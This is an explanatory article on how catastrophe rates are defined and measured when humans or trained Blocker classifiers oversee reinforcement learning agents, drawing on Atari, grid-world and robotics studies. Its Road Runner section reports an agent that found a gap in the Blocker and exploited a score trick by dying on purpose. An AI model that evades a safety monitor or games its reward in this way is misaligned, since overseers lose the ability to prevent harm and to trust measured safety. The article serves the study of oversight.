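# Measuring catastrophe rates in reinforcement learning with human oversight

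## What counts as a catastrophe when a person oversees a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Trial and error is a poor method when a single mistake can do serious harm, as when a car hits a pedestrian, so people who train such programs in risky settings often have a human overseer ready to stop an action before it happens. The catastrophe rate is the number of unacceptable events divided by the exposure, which is the number of steps, episodes or training runs in which they could have happened. Engineers need this rate to know whether the oversight works and whether they can relax it. The rate depends on what they count as a catastrophe, and researchers have defined that in more than one way.

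### An agent on a grid with lava

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) explains human oversight with a small grid of squares, a few of which are lava pits. A program moves a marker from square to square. In the standard terms, defined in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the program is the *agent* and everything outside it is the *environment*. The marker's current square is the *state*, and a move up, down, left or right is an *action*. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*, which is +1 at the goal, −200 in the lava and 0 everywhere else. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase total reward over the long run. If the marker returns to a starting square whenever it reaches the goal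 or falls into a pit, each trip is an *episode*.

To find the goal, the agent must sometimes make moves whose results it does not know, which is called *exploration*. Many agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn the value of each action from its results without building a model of the environment. Before its first fall, such an agent has no reason to treat a step into the lava differently from any other untried step. Its estimate of that move drops only after it receives the −200. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states more generally that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result.

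*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen tells them apart. The agent risks missing the high reward if it ignores an action, and getting low reward forever if it tries one. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, often because each episode ends in a reset. That assumption is harmless on a grid, but no reset can undo the harm when a real car hits someone.

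Saunders and colleagues considered some ways around the problem. An agent that builds a model of its world might infer that a substance is deadly without touching it, much as chemists avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever touched. An agent could also make its mistakes in a simulator, but people can't be simulated accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Or it could begin by imitating a human, which is far safer than starting with random behaviour. But any departure from the human's conduct can still be unsafe, and further reinforcement learning can reintroduce catastrophic behaviour. These limits explain the interest in having a person who can block the agent's first attempt at a catastrophic action.

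### Judged actions and stipulated outcomes

One way to define a catastrophe is to let the overseer decide. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They deliberately give no further formal definition, and the overseer specifies the class by what she blocks. This approach suits environments where accidents are too varied for a written rule to cover. However, it makes the measured count depend on the overseer, since a more nervous one watching the same agent would record more catastrophes.

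The alternative is to define a catastrophe in advance as a specific outcome. Saunders and colleagues had to do this in their experiments on Atari video games, because a program's deaths in a game do no real harm. In the tennis game Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle went close to the bottom of the screen. A program can detect this event, and a second researcher can recount it and get the same number. Research on constrained learning similarly assigns each unsafe step a *cost*, a signal separate from the reward. However, such definitions depend on the judgment of whoever chooses them, and moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen is harmless in ordinary Pong.

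Researchers usually separate catastrophes from other mistakes because some harms are irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, whatever its scale, including serious medical errors, robotic vehicle crashes and discriminatory sentencing as well as society-wide disasters. Merely poor actions don't count, such as a learning car driving too slowly for weeks or an agent on the grid wandering in circles and earning nothing. Abel and colleagues describe the difference as one of orders of magnitude in cost.

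That gap makes the overseer's job easier, as Abel and colleagues show with a short argument. Suppose the overseer can estimate the long-run value of every action to within some amount β. In each state she blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate. She never blocks the best action, because at worst she rates it β too low and a rival β too high, which puts it 2β behind. Any action she allows is at most 4β worse than the best one, because its estimate is at most 2β lower and each of the two estimates can be off by β. On the grid, an overseer whose estimates are within 10 points of the truth will stop every step into the lava, though she cannot tell a direct route to the goal from a detour. The argument fails if the bound doesn't hold everywhere, as when a person doesn't know that a certain square contains lava and is therefore wrong about it by some 200 points.

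Catastrophes also differ in how early the overseer must act to prevent them. Abel and colleagues compare a slow car, which can brake at the last second, with one that has too much momentum to stop, so the overseer must see the danger well before the collision. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if changing course just before it would avert it. Every fall on the grid is locally avoidable, since a different last move would prevent it. If the floor were ice, and each push sent the marker sliding until it met an obstacle, the fatal move could come many squares earlier. Similarly, the decisive error in Pong often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

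Saunders and colleagues chose only locally avoidable catastrophes for their experiments, so that the overseer could prevent them by recognising an imminent event and supplying a safe action, without any skill at the game. They expected their scheme to be more useful for this type of catastrophe. When the outcome is settled long before the catastrophe happens, it is also unclear which action to call catastrophic, so a definition based on single actions works less well.

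### The oversight loop

At every step, the agent proposes an action, and the overseer inspects it and the current state before the action reaches the environment. If the action is acceptable, it goes through. If it is catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe action and replaces the reward that follows with a penalty. In Abel and colleagues' version, the overseer blocks the catastrophic action without substituting another, so the agent stays on the same square and receives a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a person intervened, so it learns as if the edge of the lava were a wall with a large penalty for hitting it.

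Blocking a catastrophic action prevents the harm that time, and penalising the agent makes it less likely to propose the action again. An *attempted catastrophe* is any proposal of a catastrophic action, whether or not the overseer stops it, and a *realised catastrophe* is one that happens.

Human takeover of this sort is current practice in robot learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) surveys such methods, including RLIF, which gives a negative reward when an intervention starts. It notes that the operator generally still has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and produce the corrective action. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, say that relying on a watching human limits how long and how widely anyone can train, because of fatigue, delay and cost. A game-playing agent may need 100 million steps, which Saunders and colleagues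 call infeasible for a person to watch.

In a small environment, a table of blocked actions can eventually replace the human overseer. Abel and colleagues store each state-action pair the human blocks in a table, and a program blocks that pair automatically from then on. The human can stop overseeing once the table holds every catastrophic pair, although this may not happen until the agent has attempted each catastrophic pair once. The table fills quickly in a ten-by-ten grid, which has only 400 pairs of square and move.

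In large environments, such as a street or a stream of camera images, the agent will probably never meet exactly the same state twice, so a table of past cases would never match a new one. Abel and colleagues therefore propose replacing the table with a classifier. It is trained on the overseer's decisions, labelled "catastrophic" or "not catastrophic", and takes over once it does well on examples held back from training. They sketched this approach and tested the blocking in a simple video game, with a program standing in for the human. Saunders and colleagues built the full system with real overseers and named the classifier the *Blocker*.

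Everything then rests on generalisation, the step from cases the overseer judged to cases she never saw. Plaut, Zhu and Russell state one version of the assumption exactly. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let π(x) be what a human mentor would do there. They assume that for any two situations x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

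where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations. In words, borrowing the mentor's answer from a nearby case costs little, and the possible loss grows with the distance. Even so, they prove that in general a learner must either keep consulting the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The questions can safely become rare only if the mentor's way of acting is also simple enough to learn in a standard technical sense.

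Abel and colleagues had already noted a related difficulty for classifiers. To prevent every catastrophe, the classifier must recognize every catastrophic case. But the cases change as the agent learns and visits new places, so a classifier that scores well on held-out examples may do worse later.

### When the judge cannot tell

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a more abstract formulation called "learning with catastrophes". An oracle, which may be a person, judges each episode as a whole from a transcript of what the agent observed and did. The oracle labels the transcript catastrophic if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the agent's observations were plausible ones that it should have been able to handle. Under this definition, a driver who stops correctly and is then rammed from behind has not committed a catastrophe, however bad the outcome.

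Unlike the overseer in the loop, the oracle is unavailable while the agent acts, since nobody has time to review each move. Before and between real episodes, it can judge any transcript, including invented ones, so training can begin with invented catastrophes. In principle, the designer searches all possible environments for one in which the agent errs, adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until the search finds nothing. Because the search is exponentially large, Christiano suggested replacing it with a second program trained to provoke catastrophes. The scheme also requires that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does.

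He accepted a human as the oracle only for weak systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, so he wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the system in training. The same objection applies to the definition used by Saunders and colleagues. If a catastrophe is whatever the overseer deems unacceptable, a harm she fails to recognise is not counted. A measured rate of zero could therefore mean either that the agent is safe or that the overseer failed to recognise the harm it did.

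### During training and afterwards

Christiano's formulation has two versions, which correspond to different catastrophe rates. In the online version, the agent learns while it acts in the world, and one real catastrophe at any point counts as failure. In the batch version, the agent trains first and is judged only on its behaviour afterwards, so catastrophes during training carry no penalty.

The catastrophe rate during training matters whenever training affects the real world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell score a learner by the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, where each factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one step, given that none has happened so far. The product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole learning period, so small risks compound. With a 0.9999 chance at each of 10,000 steps, the agent avoids catastrophe throughout about 37% of the time. An observer can't see these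 probabilities, only whether a catastrophe occurred. Some theoretical measures ignore what happened earlier in training. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that if a measure compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, an agent that has already caused irreparable damage scores perfectly, because no later choice makes any difference.

Two agents can also perform almost equally well at the end of training even if one did much worse along the way. Abel and colleagues used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, and added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. A program blocked one group of agents from doing so. After 400,000 actions, the unprotected agents performed almost as well as the protected ones, averaged over 16 trials, but their total reward over the whole period was about five times worse. Although this compares reward rather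 than the number of violations, someone who tested only the finished agents would have missed most of the difference.

Exploration can make the two rates differ for a single agent. In a common exercise for students, an agent must walk from one end of a cliff to the other. An agent trained with Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge. It sometimes falls while it is still making occasional random moves, but never falls on the same route once those moves are switched off.

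The aim for the finished agent is to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in deployment, which *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) calls high-stakes reliability. A clean training record is weak evidence of this, because some failures may never come up in ordinary training and so go uncorrected. Saunders and colleagues keep the Blocker permanently to guard against random exploration and against the agent forgetting what it learned. An engineer who removes it needs a new measurement, because the old rate was measured with the agent and the Blocker together.

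## What happened when people blocked catastrophes in Atari games?

Saunders and colleagues tested the oversight loop, which they called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), with real people on three Atari games. They wanted an agent to master each game without causing a single catastrophe, even in its first random moves. HIRL achieved this in Pong and Space Invaders but not in Road Runner. Later researchers have built on HIRL and compared their own methods with it.

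### Three games and three phases

The researchers treated one event in each game as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was the paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens from behind defensive barriers, it was shooting a barrier. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on Level 1. All three events are locally avoidable. For example, the bird can run away from the coyote.

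In the first phase, a person watched every frame of a new agent's play for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action. Saunders and Sastry did this themselves and slowed the games down so that they could keep up.

The researchers then paused the game and trained the Blocker on the recorded decisions. The Blocker was a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise patterns in images. It received a larger, colour version of the greyscale image given to the agent. A very small network was enough for Pong, but Space Invaders and Road Runner needed a bigger one.

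In the third phase, the Blocker took over from the human, and the agent played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. In Pong, the Blocker replaced blocked actions with "up". In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it rejected the action and made the agent choose again. It never rejected the action it scored as least dangerous, so that the agent always had at least one move.

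For comparison, one agent played with no oversight. Another, the Reward Shaping agent, began under a human who blocked every catastrophe, but afterwards its catastrophic actions were only penalized, not blocked. This agent was bound to cause some catastrophes at first, but if penalties work, its catastrophe rate should soon have dropped to zero. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers made the penalty larger than the most an agent could score in a whole episode, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. They could not do this in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm there converts every reward to +1 or −1, which made the penalty for a catastrophe no larger than the reward for one successful shot.

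### Setting the Blocker's threshold

The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold that the engineer chooses. The *miss rate* is the share of attempted catastrophes that get through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe actions that the Blocker stops. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. If a catastrophic move in Pong scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 blocks the move, but also blocks every safe move that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

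Saunders and colleagues looked for a threshold with no misses and accepted false alarms, because a miss in these experiments was a catastrophe, while a false alarm lost the agent one move. They started with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raised it gradually until the agent could learn the game. Zero catastrophes is a good result only if the agent also learns to play well, since an agent whose Blocker stops nearly everything would also have none.

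### The counts

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong, they had no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen. Space Invaders and Road Runner do give players a reason to avoid the catastrophes, but the agents never became good enough to learn this.

With HIRL, the agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well, though the runs may have been too short to reveal a small catastrophe rate. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

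The Reward Shaping agent caused far fewer catastrophes than the agent with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the games. Saunders and colleagues plot its total catastrophes in a short 2018 conference version of the work. The Pong total stays below 100 over about 16 million frames, while the scale of the Space Invaders plot runs to 180,000. The weak penalty in Space Invaders may explain some of this difference. The HIRL agent also improved faster and scored better than the Reward Shaping agent, even though replacing an agent's moves changes how the game responds to it, which could have made the game harder to learn.

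A Blocker trained on one agent might fail on another that behaves differently, so the researchers tested the Pong Blocker on several more agents. Some had different network designs, one used a different learning algorithm, and one sought out catastrophes because the researchers had earlier rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt, and all the agents mastered the game. This is good evidence that the Blocker had learned the rule itself. The rule was very simple, though, because it concerned only the paddle's position on the screen.

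### Forgetting what is dangerous

The Reward Shaping agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the Pong screen most of the time, and Saunders and colleagues wanted to know why it kept going back. One possible cause was chance. The training algorithm, A3C, gives each action a probability and picks at random according to these probabilities, so it occasionally picks an action it rates as terrible. Another possible cause was that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. A neural network stores all its knowledge in one set of numbers, and each new experience adjusts these numbers, which can erase older lessons. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of knowledge and not to the events that an overseer blocks.

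To tell these causes apart, the researchers counted how often the HIRL agent attempted a catastrophe in Pong. The Blocker stopped every attempt, so the count shows roughly how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without it. In some runs, they made the agent always take its top-rated action, to remove chance from its choices. In others, they stopped it from learning by setting its learning rate to zero. The learning rate controls how much each experience changes the network. The results are below, with the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, in brackets.

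| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the top-rated action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing random choice while the agent was still learning raised the rate of attempted catastrophes from 0.012 to 0.079 per episode, which suggests that chance was not the main cause. Stopping the learning brought the rate down to 0.003 with random choice and to zero without it. Saunders and colleagues took this as strong evidence of forgetting. They also found that, after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. These swings may explain the 0.079 rate, because an agent that always takes its top-rated action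 will take a catastrophic one whenever it is rated highest. The swings also mean that an agent's rate with learning switched off may depend on when learning stopped.

This kind of forgetting is hard to fix with more training. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience all comes from safe play, so it gradually forgets the lesson and causes the catastrophe again. Researchers call this cycle the "Sisyphean curse", after the man in Greek myth who must push a boulder up a hill forever. In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders applied the idea to a car that learns from penalties. For as long as training continued, the car would occasionally need to run over a few people to remember that this is bad, although in practice someone would stop it after the first death. The Blocker avoids this cycle because its training ends before it takes over.

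Forgetting has also appeared outside Atari games. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on five simulated control tasks and found that an unprotected agent kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off. They reduced the problem by splitting the agent's past experience into safe and unsafe parts and training it equally on both. With this change, an agent under HIRL had significantly fewer catastrophes than the unprotected agent, even on tasks where the blocking worked badly. Because of forgetting, a low catastrophe rate at one point in training does not guarantee a low rate later.

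### A gap in the Road Runner Blocker

Reinforcement learning agents are known to learn to get themselves killed on purpose in Road Runner. An agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 has to repeat part of the level, where it can earn more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this the Score Exploit. A perfect Blocker would rule it out by preventing every death on Level 1.

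An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of the exploit. The death rate was very low early in training, apart from a few spikes, but after 16 million frames it climbed almost to the level of the agent with no oversight. In videos of the play, the researchers saw the agent move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The bird looks different at the top of the screen than it does elsewhere, which presumably led the Blocker to misjudge the danger.

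The agent could get past the Blocker by trial and error, without understanding it. It tries many moves at random, and the Blocker penalises the fatal ones that it recognises. If the Blocker misses a fatal move that gains extra points, the agent learns to repeat it. Reinforcement learning thus works as a search for the Blocker's mistakes, and the agent needs to find only one that increases its score. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different gaps in an even earlier Blocker.

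The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so the overseers' labeling mistakes had evidently caused many of the deaths. The repaired Blocker may still have had gaps, though, because the faulty one had also appeared to work well after 15 million frames.

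### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimated how much human labour their method would need in harder environments. The time a person spends watching is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them, and N is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as training examples. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation on average, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

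ρ was only 166 because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, a person would have had to watch for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days around the clock. At eight hours a day, teaching the Blocker this one very simple rule would have taken about 330 days.

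The Blocker therefore takes more human time to train when the agent is safer, because it learns from examples of catastrophic actions and gets them only when the agent proposes them. The overseer saw an example about every two minutes with the new Pong agent, but would wait about 22 hours for each one with the careful agent. Algorithms that learn faster can also increase the human's workload, because the agent learns to avoid catastrophes before it has supplied enough examples.

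The problem came up in Space Invaders, where the agent starts at the left of the screen. When the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 70 hours of labelling to collect examples from all three barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre and others at the right, and returned to the normal start once the human phase ended.

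Human oversight also takes longer when an agent reaches some catastrophes only late in training. Suppose that walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. The three games in the experiment avoided this difficulty because their catastrophes can happen from the start. Saunders said in the 2020 interview that full handover may be impossible in many domains. If an agent meets new situations late in training, either a person has to watch the whole time or some method has to detect the new situations and call the person back.

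However, the method did save human time in the easier games. In the 2018 version, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same speed, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The two figures agree if the 5 million includes frames the agent never acted on, since its software used only every fourth frame.

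Of the three quantities in the formula, t is the hardest to reduce, because a person needs at least about 0.1 seconds to judge an observation. A classifier that learns from fewer examples could lower N. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early could lower ρ, as could calling the human only when the agent nears danger or an unfamiliar situation. A program that decides when to call the human must be nearly perfectly reliable, like the Blocker, because it must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe. Seeking out catastrophes is also risky when they are real. The overseer in Pong had to stop about 120 attempts, and a person who missed 1% of them would let one or two happen.

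Xu and colleagues reused the formula and deliberately lowered ρ in their simulated tasks. They hid the game's own penalties for catastrophes from the agent so that it would not quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and they started some episodes next to an obstacle. At about 0.1 seconds per judgment, the human phase lasted about three hours for the simpler tasks and five hours for a four-legged walking robot. Both methods require control over the environment, which is much more limited for a car on a public road.

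### Blocking combined with a model of the world

Later researchers tried to reduce catastrophes with agents that learn to predict what their actions will do. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used two small grid worlds, one with squares of fire and the other, called Island Navigation, surrounded by water. Their hybrid agent first learned a model of the grid and used it to plan moves, then continued with model-free learning from its successful attempts. A person blocked unsafe moves for the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, before a Blocker took over. The researchers counted every entry into fire or water during training.

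| Training method | Fire grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no Blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

In the fire grid, learning a model prevented about as many catastrophes as adding a Blocker, and the two together prevented nearly all of them. In Island Navigation, the Blocker did little for the model-free agent, preventing only 31 of 188 catastrophes. This is surprising because the Blockers had done well on examples that Prakash and colleagues held back from training. After 1,000 steps of human labels, the Blocker trained on a model-free agent's play caught 96% of the bad moves in those examples, and the one trained on the planning agent's play caught all of them. Performance on held-back examples is evidently a poor guide to how many catastrophes a Blocker will prevent once an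 agent is learning alongside it.

Across four sizes of training set, the Blocker trained on the planning agent's play caught an average of 98% of bad moves, and the other Blocker caught 98.5%. These figures come from Prakash and colleagues, who nevertheless claim that the first Blocker caught more on average. Its advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. After 2,000 steps, it caught every bad move and stopped no safe ones, while 22% of the moves that the other Blocker stopped were safe.

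Xu and colleagues used a learned model to look ahead for catastrophes that a last-second change of action cannot prevent. Before each move, their program simulated up to ten further steps, and a group of Blockers checked whether any of them led to a catastrophe. If so, a planner chose a safer action. They tested this on a puck that must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version the puck could stop at once, and in the other it needed many steps to brake. HIRL worked well in the first version but did not reliably prevent catastrophes in the second. Xu and colleagues' method came close to zero catastrophes in both, and it also had fewer than HIRL on the harder tasks.

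A weak agent can look safe because it never reaches the danger. In one task from their comparison, a walking robot had to get past an obstacle. An agent trained with a standard algorithm called PPO caused few catastrophes for much of its training because it had not yet learned to walk that far. Its count rose suddenly later on.

### Feedback on imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) removed the human from the loop during training and asked for judgments of behaviour that had not happened, much as Christiano had proposed with invented transcripts. They trained a model of the environment and used it to generate imagined sequences of moves, including some that looked dangerous. A user labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the agent learned from the labels. In a navigation task with a trap, this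 method recognised every unsafe state and the finished agent never entered the trap, while agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

In some respects, these figures make the method look better than it is. The users were programs that always gave the correct label. The comparison agents trained in the corner opposite the trap and rarely went near it, but their test began beside it. Reddy and colleagues therefore called the failures unsurprising. The method also learned its environment model from random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states, although the same model can then be used for many tasks.

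Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena with no walls, where falling off the edge counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, and the researchers trained the environment model on these 160 hours of play. Contractors spent another ten hours judging imagined clips. Even in the best case, a standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The new method had 3 to 20 times fewer falls.

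All the falls during training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The researchers had not tried hard to prevent these falls, and they argue that more careful contractors would bring the number close to zero. When they discarded every recording that contained a fall and trained again, the finished agent was about as safe as before, so it did not need the falls to learn to be safe. The safer agent did less of its task, collecting two apples on average while the standard agent collected all three.

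### What recent robotics work counts

Researchers who let people take over robots during training now tend to count how often this happens. *UniIntervene++* replaces most of the operator's interventions with automatic ones. Across five tasks with a real robot arm, it had an average human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a method that relies on a human operator, and its success rate was 89.67% rather than 83.67%. These figures measure the operator's workload and the robot's skill, but they measure harm poorly because an operator may step in to speed up a slow robot as well as to prevent damage. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) comes closer to measuring safety, because it tracks how often the robot departs from an expert's choice in safety-critical states.

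*GAINS* (2026) still counts violations directly. An episode ends when the robot succeeds, runs out of time or breaks a safety limit by leaving its workspace, moving too fast or hitting itself. The safety violation rate is the share of episodes that end in a violation, and some experiments use the total number of violations during training. A program can check all three limits, so the count does not depend on the overseer's judgment. But the count misses any harm that nobody defined in advance, such as a robot knocking over a glass within its workspace and below its speed limit.

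*Q-OIL* (2026) provides new evidence on how reliable human overseers are. Eight people who knew how to operate robots by remote control each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. The human's action was better than the robot's in between 51.8% and 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of long-run value. The participants were judging progress rather than danger, so these figures don't estimate how often a person would miss a catastrophe. They do suggest that a Blocker trained on interventions of this kind would learn many mistakes along with the rule.

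## What should be counted when the overseer blocks the harm?

When an overseer can block actions, the log is easy to misread because it mixes several counts. It includes attempted catastrophes, realised catastrophes and *blocks*, which are all the actions the overseer stopped, including safe ones she stopped by mistake. An engineer who wants to remove the overseer also needs to know how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without her, which no log records.

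Suppose an agent takes a million actions under a Blocker, and 100 of them are attempted catastrophes. The Blocker has a miss rate of 2%, so it stops 98 attempts and lets two through. It has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it also stops about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe actions.

| Count | Number in the run |
|---|---|
| Attempted catastrophes | 100 |
| Blocks | about 1,098 |
| Realised catastrophes | 2 |
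| Catastrophes without an overseer | unknown |

The engineer sees the blocks and, if someone notices them, the two harms. Counting every block as an attempt overstates the number of attempts elevenfold, while counting only the two harms understates it fiftyfold. Two is the right count of harms for the agent and the Blocker together, but she can't use it to predict what would happen if she removed the Blocker.

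### Recovering the attempts from the blocks

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a screening test misses some patients and flags some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives the usual correction.

Let q be the share of steps on which the agent attempts a catastrophe, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The Blocker stops a share 1 − m of the attempts and a share f of the safe actions, so the share of all steps that it blocks is

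p = (1 − m)q + f(1 − q).

Collecting the terms in q gives p − f = q(1 − m − f), and so

q = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the example, p is 0.001098, which gives q = 0.000098 / 0.979 ≈ 0.0001, or about 100 attempts in a million steps. This is the right answer, but getting it requires knowing the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the engineer believed the rate was 0.09%, she would get about 202 attempts. If she believed it was 0.11%, she would expect 1,100 false alarms, which is more than the total number of blocks, and the formula would give about −2 attempts. Analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, as *From Alarms to Probabilities* does when it applies the correction to alarms on industrial machines.

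The estimate is this fragile because about 91% of the blocks are false alarms, so the formula takes the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers. The miss rate matters much less here. If the engineer assumed it was 4%, she would get 102 attempts.

She would need to check about 400,000 safe steps by hand to measure the false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Checking the blocks is much faster. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the time a person needed in Pong, someone could review all 1,098 blocks in about 15 minutes and find the 98 correct ones. The formula then reduces to the number of correct blocks divided by 1 − m, which gives 98 / 0.98 = 100.

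She still has to know the miss rate, and the missed catastrophes are hidden among the steps that nobody flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that checks AI agents handling transactions and catches about a fifth of known failure patterns. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate may be between 29% and 56%, and if it reports almost none, the true rate could be nearly anything. These numbers are only illustrative, because the judge's sensitivity is measured per failure pattern and its reported rate per conversation turn. Using a Blocker's per-frame miss rate to correct a count of deaths would mix units in the same way, since a Blocker that misses a danger in one frame may catch it in the next.

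The correction is useless when m and f add up to 1. The Blocker then stops safe and catastrophic actions at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. Close to that point the estimate becomes unstable.

The formula also assumes that both error rates stay constant. In the study of machine alarms, the reviewer wrongly flagged about 58% of normal recordings in a blind test on hard cases. For groups of easier recordings, the researchers assumed a rate of 5% to 10% and corrected each group separately. A learning agent keeps changing the mix of cases that its overseer has to judge. The Road Runner Blocker missed few deaths until the agent found the corner of the screen that the Blocker misjudged. An engineer therefore needs a new sample of checked steps from the same stretch of training as the count she is correcting.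 The error rates may also change when a Blocker is moved to a new agent. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers can reuse a judge's measured error rates on a different AI model only if the judge errs equally often on both models.

### Why people take over

A human overseer who blocks a safe action often hasn't made a mistake, because people also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. According to *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), human effort in robot training goes mainly into attempts that are safe but making no progress. The paper's intervention rate is the number of steps under human control divided by the total number of steps, so a ten-second correction of a badly folded towel counts ten times as much as a one-second grab that prevents a collision.

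*AURA* (2026), on robots that navigate city streets, separates two reasons for a takeover. One is collision risk, which the system detects when more than 10% of the robot's predicted path, drawn onto the camera image, covers walls or other obstacles. The other is a path that does not follow the person's instructions. A combined total would rise if the robot misunderstood more street directions, even if it never came near a wall. Logging the reason for each takeover avoids this, at least where the operator can give one.

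People are also inconsistent about when to step in. For *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked the moment at which they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (over three seconds). An operator who steps in early will sometimes stop a robot that was about to correct itself, and one who steps in late will sometimes fail to prevent the harm. The same behaviour can therefore produce different numbers of interventions and accidents.

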